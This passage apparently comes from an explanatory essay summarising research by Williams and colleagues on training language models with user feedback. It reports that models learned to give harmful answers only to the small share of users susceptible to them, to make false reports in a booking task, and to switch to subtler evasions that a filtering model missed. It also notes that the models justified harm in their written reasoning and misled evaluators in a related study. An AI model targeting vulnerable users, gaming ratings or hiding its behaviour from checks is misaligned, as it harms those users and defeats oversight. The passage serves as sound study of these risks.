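Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful answers in conversations about personal problems, the model learned to give those users such answers while treating the others appropriately. In the checking game, a learner that can't tell people apart would work honestly if 98% of them checked. A learner that can identify the 2% who trust it applies the threshold to each group separately and stages only with that 2%. High average scrutiny therefore does not protect the people who scrutinise least.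 Paid annotators are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about who will rate it, so it has to choose behaviour that works across the whole pool.

Safety measures helped only partly. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the trained model replaced its false reports with a subtler way of avoiding bad ratings, which the second model often missed. Scores on common tests for flattery and toxic language often did not worsen, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they barely differed from those before training. The trained model's written reasoning was not a reliable way to detect harm either, because the model almost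 always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, especially in the conversations about risky decisions. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. Neither result shows what happens when users know that the system is learning from their ratings and become more suspicious as it changes. The listeners in the music experiment changed their behaviour after a sentence of instructions, so informed users might well change theirs too, but only in response to what they had heard about or could see.

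Later work suggests that models do not adapt to individuals this well without such training. The models in the block-building study hardly adjusted their questions to the unreliable speaker. No one had trained them on that speaker's feedback, whereas the training by Williams and colleagues rewarded any behaviour that treated the two groups of users differently. A developer who tests a model before training it on user feedback could therefore find little sign of targeting, and the training could still produce it.
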